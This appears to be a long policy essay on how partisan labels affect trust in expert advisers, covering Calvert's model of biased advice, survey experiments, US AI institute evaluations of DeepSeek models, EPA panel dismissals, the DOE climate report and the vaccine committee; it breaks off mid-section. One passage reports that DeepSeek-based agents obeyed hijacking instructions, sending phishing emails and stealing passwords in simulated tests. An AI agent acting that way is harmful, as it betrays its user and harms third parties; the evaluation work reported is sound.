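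In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) considered a decision maker whose only aim is to get the best outcome using imperfect knowledge and imperfect advice. Under certain reasonable circumstances, such a person should prefer sources that lean the same way they do. According to Calvert, this result does not depend on biased advice being cheaper or more pleasant to hear.

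For example, suppose an official wants companies to release their models and would stop a release only if the chance of danger were above 70%. A warning from the balanced adviser would raise the official's estimate only to 67%, too low to change the decision, but a warning from the skeptic would raise it to 79%. An unusually cautious official, who would approve a model only if the chance of danger were below 4%, should consult the alarmist, whose reassurance could bring the estimate below that threshold.

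Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

A label therefore changes an expert's influence but doesn't necessarily destroy it. If Republicans consider Paul Christiano an alarmist, they will discount his warnings but should find it very reassuring if he calls a model safe. Warnings should carry the most weight when they come from people known for playing down the danger. Bankers had to take Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning about Mythos seriously, perhaps partly because he served in an administration that had dismissed such fears.

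### When the calculation misleads

A listener may mistake a balanced adviser for an alarmist. After a warning, that listener will put the probability of danger at 28% when it is actually 67%. If they act only above 50%, they will ignore every warning, including the 160 correct ones. An adviser's party is a poor guide to how often they raise false alarms. A long record of published verdicts would be a much better guide, but AI testers don't have one yet, and there aren't many past catastrophes against which to check predictions of catastrophe.

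People also disagree about which way an adviser is biased. An AI executive who warns about AI seems to be speaking against the company's interest, which should make the warning persuasive. Anyone who accepts David Sacks's account of Anthropic will think the warning serves the company's interest. That view may help explain why conservatives in Engagious' focus groups were unmoved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei.

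The calculation also assumes that the adviser's habits are fixed, but real advisers adapt to their audience. An expert who expects listeners to discount warnings might exaggerate them or give fewer. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but eventually replaces the informed adviser. A label that makes an expert seem more biased than they are could therefore lead to the replacement of the better-informed adviser.

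Finally, readers can use Bayes' rule to weigh an institute's verdict only if they know what the verdict is. While officials withheld the US institute's reports in 2026, outsiders couldn't tell a clean result from a suppressed warning. Readers can infer bad news from silence if an institute publishes all its reassuring results, but not if it withholds everything.

### Scientists who show their politics

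The best experiment on this subject concerns the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans online in July and August 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers the 3,885 who supported either Biden or Trump.

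Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Both effects are large, and the first is more than twice the gap between Trump and Biden supporters in the control group. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly or not at all. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates, which was apparently its purpose.

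Trump supporters' behavior changed too. Zhang offered participants a choice of sources for articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the control group asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Reading about the endorsement also lowered their ratings of American scientists in general, though by much less, at 0.13 standard deviations for being informed and 0.16 for being unbiased.

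Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one, which fits the Bayesian account well. If a reminder of politics alone had caused the loss, both groups should have reacted about equally. Trump supporters seem to have learned something about the journal and revised their opinion of it.

However, trust in a source differs from belief in a finding. Zhang also showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The endorsement had no significant effect on whether Trump supporters believed the statement. Most had presumably made up their minds about the climate long before. A test result for a new AI model would be unfamiliar to nearly everyone, so a label might affect belief more in that case, but this is a guess.

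The experiment took place on a single occasion, so it can't show how long the distrust lasts. Zhang also showed the endorsement to people who might not otherwise have heard of it. The closest parallel in AI, Dario Amodei's endorsement of Kamala Harris, had not visibly divided the parties' voters over Anthropic by 2026, perhaps because few of them had heard of it.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they take political sides. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) analyzed Twitter posts by about 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44% had taken a position on at least one of five contentious topics, such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7% of other American users. They then asked a representative sample of 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose political posts were based on real ones. The table shows the losses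 relative to a politically neutral scientist.

| Scientist's posts | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

Strongly Republican scientists face a larger credibility penalty partly because respondents from both parties penalized them. Democratic respondents rated Democratic and neutral scientists about equally and Republican scientists lower. Republican respondents rated moderately Republican scientists highest and the most conservative ones somewhat lower, though still above Democratic scientists. Alabrese and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people and found the same main results.

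One survey covered 135 journalists, many of them liberal, in several countries. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalty for Democrats was too small to distinguish from zero. A party label can affect which experts the public hears from, as well as which ones it believes.

An expert who avoids party politics may still get a partisan label because of the subject they study. In one experimental task, economists who merely shared research on a politically charged topic lost credibility with people whose politics the research didn't suit. But in an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017), climate scientists who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility, except when they supported nuclear power. Calling for compulsory tests therefore probably damages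 an AI tester's credibility much less than endorsing a candidate would.

American conservatives are also less likely to trust scientists in the first place. Gordon Gauchat's research on surveys from 1974 to 2010, which Zhang cites, is part of the evidence that trust in the scientific community has fallen most on the political right. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, confirms that liberals generally trust scientists more than conservatives do. The gap varies by scientific occupation, so we can't assume that AI testers face the same distrust as climate scientists. Both studies concern ideology, which overlaps with party but isn't the same thing.

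### Warnings, corrections and unexpected messengers

Some of this damage may be preventable. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) ran survey experiments about fracking and carbon nanotubes (tiny structures with uses in energy technology) on nationally representative samples of Americans. They use "politicization" to mean messages that cast doubt on science, rather than political control. Such a message might suggest that politics has made it hard to know what to believe.

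Such messages weakened the influence of a scientific consensus. Warning people about the messages in advance reduced this effect and made the consensus more persuasive. Corrections afterward helped less than warnings, but they worked especially well when people had a reason to want an accurate answer. Slides from the Society for Risk Analysis summarize these results (SRA 2018).

In a later experiment on climate change, *Do partisanship and politicization undermine the impact of a scientific consensus message* (2018), Bolsen and Druckman found that party identity could weaken the effect of a consensus statement, and that messages casting doubt on the science could weaken it even more. This is a reason not to expect too much from consensus statements on AI, particularly since experts agree much less about catastrophic AI risk than about the causes of climate change.

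The choice of messenger can also help. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed either the environment or national security, and attributed it to one of four sources. Messages from Republican leaders or military leaders could be more effective than the same messages from other sources. Calvert's argument predicts roughly this result for Republican leaders, because few people expect such an appeal from them.

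Researchers have published very few experiments of this kind on AI, and perhaps none that shows people the same AI policy or test result under different party names. The closest work is correlational. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor all four forms of AI moderation in its survey. In the paper's interpretation, this is consistent with party cues, but people may support those parties because of values that also lead them to favor moderation.

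### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The US institute's tests of Chinese models illustrate these ideas well because a politician with an obvious preference announced the results. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. One American model also cost 35%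 less for similar performance.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center's scientists were more careful. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, they said that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that the measurements had known "methodological limitations". A reader who saw only Lutnick's statement could easily take the evaluation for an advertisement.

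Eric Hartford, who develops AI models without the usual restrictions, called it a "political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spying. He also accused the center of confusing DeepSeek's own online service, which sends data to China, with the downloadable models, which anyone can run on their own computer without sending data. He objected to private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce, to the absence of other open models such as Meta's Llama, and to a test for Chinese bias with no equivalent test for American bias.

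Some of these objections are stronger than others. The evaluation did include an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, although a wider comparison would have shown more clearly whether weak safeguards are a problem with DeepSeek or with open models generally. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloadable models itself, so its security results don't depend on DeepSeek's online service. Private benchmarks stop developers from training a model on the answers, but they require the public to trust the tester.

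Hartford's objection about political bias is harder to answer. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong puts the rates at 5% and 12% for DeepSeek and 2% to 3% for the American models, which sounds less dramatic. i-HLS, a security news site, reports that the test used 190 questions. It is fair to measure whether models repeat propaganda, but a test that covers only one government's propaganda can't show which models are politically neutral.

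Both sides made concessions, which we should take seriously if Calvert is right. Hartford defends open models, which gave him a strong reason to deny DeepSeek's weaknesses, but he accepts that its models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned American ones and perform slightly worse on certain benchmarks.

### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation was less favorable to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, carries no statement from Lutnick. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two months.

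The estimate comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The center fitted these numbers to the results of many models and tasks, then looked for an older American model with about the same ability as V4 Pro. The closest match was GPT-5, from eight months earlier. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

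Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attributed the large gap to three of the nine benchmarks V4 Pro took. V4 Pro scored 32% on hacking, 44% on translating software between programming languages, and 46% on abstract puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%, 78% and 79%. On the other six, the two models scored within seven points of each other. The center weighted five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so these three benchmarks would carry half the total weight if the same rule were applied to all nine.

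Brand and Lambert also noted that the center had extrapolated the hacking score from part of the benchmark, and that its simple test setup did not show what models can do with the tools they were trained to use. But two of the three disputed benchmarks are wholly or partly private. V4 Pro may have done worse on them because DeepSeek couldn't prepare for them, which would make them the better guide to the model's ability. Brand and Lambert disagree with each other about how close open models are to closed ones, so this is hardly a dispute between two political camps.

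Other estimates give some idea of whether the center exaggerated. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes an admission in DeepSeek's technical paper.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
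| AISI | V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro in a simulated attack on a company network | At least 7 months |
| Brand and Lambert, citing Epoch AI's index | Open and closed models generally | 3–7 months |
| CFR, citing DeepSeek | V4 and the best models | 3–6 months |

The center's estimate of how far DeepSeek trails its competitors is the highest or close to it, but all the sources have DeepSeek behind. DeepSeek's own figure is useful as a minimum, since a company rarely benefits from overstating its competitors' lead. The estimates differ by about as much as one would expect from different tests, so the differences are weak evidence of political bias.

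### Who believes the center?

There is little direct evidence about voters, most of whom have probably never heard of the center. The experiments suggest that a label would reduce their trust in the institution more readily than it would change their existing beliefs. Democrats now trust the government less than Republicans do to regulate AI, and Lutnick's statements give them another reason to discount results about Chinese models. They might dismiss a test even though the same scientists would have run it under a Democratic secretary.

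Republican politicians have readily used the findings. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Rep. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the first evaluation would increase bipartisan support for banning DeepSeek on government devices. Budd (2026) cited both evaluations in his letter to the White House and called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for American AI companies. But rivalry with China makes it easy for both parties to accept bad news about DeepSeek. An unfavorable report on a popular American model would be a better test of politicians' trust.

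Developers have their own models and testers and can check many results themselves, so a party label should matter less to them than whether the center is competent and keeps their secrets. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes an emerging industry consensus that outside testers with some connection to a regulator should examine powerful models. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a federally overseen standards body modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Clark works for Anthropic, which has a stake in such a body, but the proposal suggests that leading companies object more to unpredictable testing than to government testing.

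Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) quotes an investment firm's estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. This doesn't show that the start-ups disbelieve the center's warnings, because they may accept some security risk for a lower price. In the British tests, tasks that cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with V4 Pro.

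Foreign testers appear to trust CAISI's technical work. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3. On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. UK AISI would have risked its reputation by signing results it doubted. Trusting the tests doesn't require agreeing with American policy, though. Chatham House, a British think tank, praised UK AISI's technical credibility and advised the British government not to follow if the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese AI.

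## Climate science advice: dismissed panels and rival reports

Disputes over whether government technical experts are impartial are new in AI but familiar in environmental science. Since 2017, Trump's officials have changed who may sit on environmental panels, dismissed whole panels, recruited a rival group of climate scientists and dismissed the people writing a major climate assessment. Biden's officials also dismissed panels.

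Most of the evidence on panels comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had 22 advisory committees in 2018. The EPA's Science Advisory Board reviews the science behind many kinds of rules. The agency's seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises on limits for pollutants such as soot and ozone. If the EPA proposes a limit that differs significantly from the committee's advice, it must explain why. An administration that wants looser or stricter limits therefore has good reason to care who is on the committee.

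### Barring the EPA's grant holders

On October 31, 2017, Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees, citing a conflict of interest. A memorandum issued with the directive warned of "the appearance or reality of potential interference" with members' independence. Pruitt told reporters, "Whatever science comes out of EPA shouldn't be political science" (Mooney, 2017, *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*).

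The concern had some basis, since a scientist who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to criticize it. But the EPA already had a narrower remedy, which let grant holders serve as long as they stayed out of matters related to their own grants. Federal ethics rules similarly let a drug company's chemist advise on standards for all AIDS vaccine trials, but didn't let a university employee help evaluate that university. Pruitt replaced the EPA's restriction with a ban on grant holders, exempting those at state, tribal and local agencies. His directive contained no matching ban on people who worked for companies the EPA regulates.

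The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees* gives another motive: Pruitt and others thought the committees were biased toward regulation. His enforcement of the directive fits that account. The directive covered all 22 committees, but according to Science he targeted only three, including the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee. E&E News' *Uneven enforcement follows Pruitt edict on science panels* reports that people with industry ties took some of the academics' seats.

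The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, measured how membership changed. The table shows the share of members from academic institutions on two of the three committees, using figures from GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019).

| Date | Science Advisory Board | Board of Scientific Counselors |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 83% (33 of 40) | 55% (6 of 11) |
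| March 2010 | 82% (32 of 39) | 56% (5 of 9) |
| January 2017 | 77% (36 of 47) | 65% (11 of 17) |
| March 2018 | 50% (22 of 44) | 20% (3 of 15) |

Academics' share of seats hardly changed in roughly the first 15 months of Obama's presidency but fell sharply over the same period of Trump's. The directive can't account for all of the fall, because GAO counted from January 2017, nine months before Pruitt signed it. Five members of the Board of Scientific Counselors had also reached the six-year service limit. GAO found no notable change at 14 of the 18 committees it examined, so the changes were targeted rather than general.

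The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately reduced the academic share of the Science Advisory Board because 77% was too much for "one stakeholder group". Rep. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, made the same argument at a 2019 hearing covered by AIP. Thomas Burke, a witness, replied that Norman was confusing scientific review with consulting interested parties, and that a review panel needs the right disciplines. Burke's point seems stronger for a panel that checks calculations than for one that recommends policy. Still, university scientists can share assumptions, and a panel made up mostly of them may lack practical knowledge of how a factory works.

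GAO also found that the EPA had appointed 20 members to the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee in 2018 without the usual documents explaining why staff recommended them. GAO reviewed 74 of the financial disclosure forms used to check for conflicts of interest, and ethics officials had not signed off on 17 of them. Government ethics reviewers had found similar gaps in forms from 2015, before the Trump administration.

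### What the courts did about the ban

Three federal courts ruled in early 2020 against the EPA's directive barring agency grant holders from its advisory panels. In New York, Judge Cote noted that the EPA "cited no examples" of grant holders giving biased advice (DTN, *EPA Science Board Directive Defeated*, 2020), and she struck down the directive on April 15 (Cote, 2020). A federal appeals court in Boston had ruled in March that agency heads must at least consider whether new limits on membership could lead to inappropriate influence (The Hill, *Court says EPA erred in blocking agency grantees*).

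A federal appeals court in Washington gave the fullest explanation a week after Cote's order. Tatel (2020), in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, wrote that the EPA had ignored its own earlier conclusion that grant holders could give independent advice, and had failed to get the Office of Government Ethics to agree to the new rule, as required. But Tatel added that nothing prevented the EPA from excluding people it had previously allowed to serve, as long as it explained why.

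In June 2020 the EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal Cote's ruling and would return to its earlier policy. It also said that the ruling did not affect its committees' current membership, so the people who had taken the excluded scientists' seats could keep them when Pruitt's ban ended after about two and a half years.

It is much harder to tell whether the advice got worse. Emmett Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) argues that because competition for EPA grants is so stiff, the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields. This argument from opponents of the ban is reasonable, but it concerns the available talent, not the quality of any report. The Science Advisory Board still criticized several of the administration's draft rollbacks during Trump's first term. Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, then took away ordinary members' say in which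 proposed rules to review.

### Dismissals under Biden and Trump

In March 2021, Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee. The EPA (2021) gave three reasons: the ban on grant holders, the previous administration's elimination of expert panels that had assisted the clean air committee, and the irregular appointments that GAO had found. Regan invited the dismissed members to reapply and later reappointed some.

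Regan's complaints were well documented, but they don't fully justify dismissing everyone. He could have reviewed the 20 irregular appointments and filled vacancies as they arose. His defenders could reply that the ban had kept qualified people from competing for any of the seats, so a new competition was the only fair remedy.

The soot standards show why both sides cared about committee membership. In Trump's first term, the consultant Tony Cox led a bitterly contested review of the standards, and in December 2020 the EPA left them unchanged. Regan's EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider them, and a week later it named the new clean air committee, which later voted for stricter standards. This is about the strongest evidence in the record that membership affects policy. But the EPA had decided to reconsider the standards before the new members started work, so the committee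 may have supported a change the administration already wanted.

Cox and another rejected candidate, the statistician Stanley Young, sued. They argued that the new committee lacked both an industry representative and anyone who disagreed with Regan about air quality. In *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that a technical committee can be fairly balanced without an industry member. The law reserves seats for a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and a state regulator, but none for industry. In July 2024 an appeals court threw out that decision because Cox and Young had not shown an injury that gave them the right to sue, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Young v. EPA*. Rejected candidates may therefore find it hard to enforce the balance requirement.

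Trump's appointees dismissed the members of both panels again on January 28, 2025, before the Senate had confirmed his nominee for EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin. *Do what y’all need to do* (Reilly, 2025) describes roughly 100 pages of internal emails about the decision. The emails contain no discussion of the reasons, although the EPA blacked out what appear to be drafts of the dismissal notice. The career official who ran the panels' staff office learned of the decision late that day and then had to forward the notice. Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge* reports that some members had two or three years left to serve.

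The EPA later said it wanted to "reverse the politicization" of the panels under Biden, referring to Regan's dismissals. Zeldin's EPA based its decision mainly on those dismissals, which Regan had based on a court ruling and an audit. It has not identified anything irregular in how Regan chose the replacements. Project 2025, a plan for governing from the conservative Heritage Foundation, had recommended resetting the boards to allow more varied scientific views.

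The clean air committee had no members for more than 13 months. When Zeldin filled it in March 2026, he made Cox the chair and appointed Young, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026). The other members are an eye doctor, two state regulators and employees of a steelmaker and a chemical company. Reilly and Guillén (2026) report in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that no member is an academic researcher, although academics usually hold most of the seats and many had been nominated.

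The new Science Advisory Board, named in April, is more conventional. Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) counts 21 academics (57%) and five people from industry among its 37 members. The academic share is higher than in March 2018, if both counts classify people the same way. The administration apparently cared most about the smaller committee, whose advice directly concerns pollution limits.

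Repeated dismissals could eventually make the panels less useful to the administrations that appoint them. In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), an environmental lawyer suggests that judges may start to doubt the panels' objectivity and give their advice less weight. The article cites no case in which this has happened. It also exaggerates in describing wholesale replacement in Trump's first term. GAO found that 45% of the Science Advisory Board left in the period after January 2017, compared with 35% in the same period after January 2009.

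### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five scientists to write their own assessment of climate science. They had strong credentials. John Christy and Roy Spencer had built the first global temperature record from satellites, Judith Curry had chaired a university department of earth and atmospheric sciences, and Ross McKitrick is an environmental economist. The physicist Steven Koonin had been an under secretary in Obama's Energy Department, so Wright evidently chose people for their views on climate rather than their party.

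The Department of Energy (2025) published the group's report on July 29. The report says that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but that the warming appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that American policies would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. According to the Department of Energy's *Climate*, the report also finds that historical data for the United States don't support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense.

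On the same day, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, which says that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and is the legal basis for federal limits on emissions. Zeldin cited the group's report to justify the plan, according to the International District Energy Association (2026). The Energy Department's scientists had reviewed the report, but outside experts had no chance to criticize it before the EPA used it. The department's announcement linked the repeal to a commitment Trump had already made, so the report probably did more to support the decision than to cause it.

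More than 85 experts organized a reply to the DOE Climate Working Group's report within the 30-day public comment period. It ran to over 430 pages, according to Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025). In the summary of *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp (2025) accuse the group of selective citation and missing statistics. For example, the group saw "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise but offered no statistical analysis. Dessler and Kopp reply that the global rate rose from about 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 in 2024. The group also used the US Corn Belt to argue that climate models overestimate warming, though the region covers less than 1% of the planet and changes in land use have offset much of its warming.

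Nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its own authors' work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the main international assessment of climate science. This rate suggests that the group relied on a narrow part of the literature, though self-citation isn't itself an error. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, worked with dozens of scientists and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in 140 pages. The total is less informative than the individual errors because it gives a small slip the same weight as a mistake that changes a conclusion.

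Curry called the experts' review "comprehensive" and a "laudable effort" but said she had skimmed it and found nothing that would change the report's conclusions, according to DeSmog's *Scores of Climate Experts Condemn Trump Climate Report as 'Junk Science'*. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), she accuses scientific societies of "consensus enforcement". That charge doesn't answer a specific objection about sea level, though scientists can be unfair to dissenters.

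The National Academies, which advise the government but are not part of it, paid for a separate study from their own endowments. *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) appeared in September, seven weeks after the EPA's proposal. It concludes that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence of harm is "beyond scientific dispute".

### The lawsuit over the working group

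The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under FACA, which requires open meetings and balanced membership. The Energy Department disbanded the group soon afterward and argued that this made the case moot. It also argued that the law didn't apply because the group had met only "to exchange facts or information" with an official. In September 2025 Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled that the group did fall under FACA but refused to issue an immediate injunction, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the government's lawyer later told Young the government was no longer contesting the merits of the case against the department.

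Young then ordered the department to release the group's records, which indicated that it had met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. On January 30, 2026, he ruled that the violations were "established as a matter of law".

The victory had little practical effect. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) had asked the court to set aside the department's unlawful actions, but Young instead declared that FACA had applied to the group and found that the release of records had made up for the secrecy, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. The judgment didn't stop the EPA from using the report, though the released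 records may help anyone who challenges the repeal in court.

### The end of the sixth National Climate Assessment

The working group had less official competition than it would have a year earlier. Shortly before Wright chose its members, the White House dismissed the people writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, over 400 scientists in all, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The assessment is the government's main report on how climate change affects the United States. The website that had published earlier editions shut down on June 30, 2025.

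Dessler and Kopp write that the National Academies reviewed drafts of those editions, and that independent editors made sure the authors responded publicly in writing to every substantive comment from the public and the Academies. A late draft of the fifth assessment was open for comment for 12 weeks, compared with 30 days for the working group's report. Dismissing the authors removed both a document and its review process, neither of which a group of five can easily replace.

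### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate scientists agree with one another far more than AI risk researchers do. A letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee cites a 2021 study that found more than 99% of peer-reviewed papers agreed that humans are changing the climate. Five dissenters therefore represent climate science poorly, while five skeptics about AI catastrophe could represent a respectable body of opinion. An AI panel of only people who expect a catastrophe would also be unbalanced.

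Outsiders also find it harder to check official claims about AI than about climate. Dessler and Kopp's colleagues could write their reply in a month because the temperature records, tide-gauge records and earlier papers were public. If officials misdescribe an unreleased AI model, usually only the developer and the government's testers have the evidence to correct them. Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, are an exception. For other models, withholding a test result does more damage than ending a climate assessment, because independent experts can't produce a substitute.

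AI also changes much faster than climate science. The National Academies could uphold a 16-year-old finding about greenhouse gases, whereas the US testing institute measures the gap between leading American and Chinese models in months. If an AI panel had no members for 13 months, as happened to the clean air committee, it could miss several generations of models. Lawsuits would be even slower, since the courts took two and a half years to end Pruitt's ban.

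The clean air committee attracts political attention largely because its advice affects enforceable limits and courts give it weight. Officials have less reason to interfere with AI testing at present, because the institute's findings don't bind anyone. If Congress made AI tests compulsory, as Senator Cantwell proposes, companies and both parties would have more to gain from choosing the testers.

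Some lessons from climate advice don't depend on how settled the science is. Broad agreement among experts didn't protect the scientists who wrote the climate assessment, so a consensus among AI researchers may not protect them either. Pruitt's ban also covered some sources of money but not others. A rule that excluded people with ties to Anthropic or Open Philanthropy but accepted investors in other AI companies would have the same fault.

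Pruitt put his rule in writing, so the courts could review it. The Commerce Department, by contrast, never explained why Collin Burns lost his job at the testing institute, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover an agency's own staff.

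## Public health advice: the vaccine committee and trust in the CDC

The vaccine committee is a better case than the environmental panels for studying how the public reacts when officials replace their advisers. Few Americans know who sits on an air pollution panel, but most parents have to decide whether to vaccinate a child, and the committee's advice guides that decision. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 of its members and announced it in The Wall Street Journal.

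### How trust in the CDC split by party

Most Republicans and Democrats trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when the COVID-19 pandemic began. In the spring of 2020, KFF, a health policy research organization, found that about nine in ten Republicans and a slightly smaller share of Democrats had at least a fair amount of trust in the agency to provide reliable information about the coronavirus. By September, the shares had fallen to about six in ten Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats. Gallup found that the share of Americans who rated the agency's performance excellent or good fell from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021.

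The CDC was partly to blame for the public's loss of trust in it. In February 2020 it sent faulty test kits to state laboratories, which delayed testing by weeks. At first it advised healthy people not to wear masks, but in April it began recommending them. In May 2021 it told vaccinated people they could go without masks indoors, then partly reversed that advice in July as a new variant spread. New evidence justified some of the changes, but the agency often explained them badly. Its director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted in 2022 that it had made serious public mistakes.

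These errors affected everyone, so they can't by themselves explain why Republicans lost more trust than Democrats. Republicans had also heard President Trump contradict the agency's scientists for months, and many disliked the state restrictions based on its advice, so elite cues and solution aversion probably both contributed.

### What the vaccine committee decides

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the CDC since 1964 on who should get which vaccines and when. Work groups review the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt its recommendations. The CDC includes adopted recommendations in the national vaccination schedules.

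The schedules are called recommendations, but several laws give them force. Murphy (2026), a federal judge, lists the main ones in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Private insurers must cover ACIP-recommended vaccines at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, must cover them too, and some veterans' benefits depend on the committee's adult schedule. The Vaccines for Children program buys vaccines for states from a list the committee draws up. The schedules also affect whether doctors are protected from lawsuits over vaccine injuries.

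A vote to weaken a recommendation can therefore change what a family pays, even if no official forbids anything.

### Were the old members compromised?

Kennedy wrote that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and made it "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". He relied partly on a 2000 House investigation, which found that four of the eight members who voted on the Rotashield vaccine in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing competing products. Rotashield was later withdrawn because of severe side effects.

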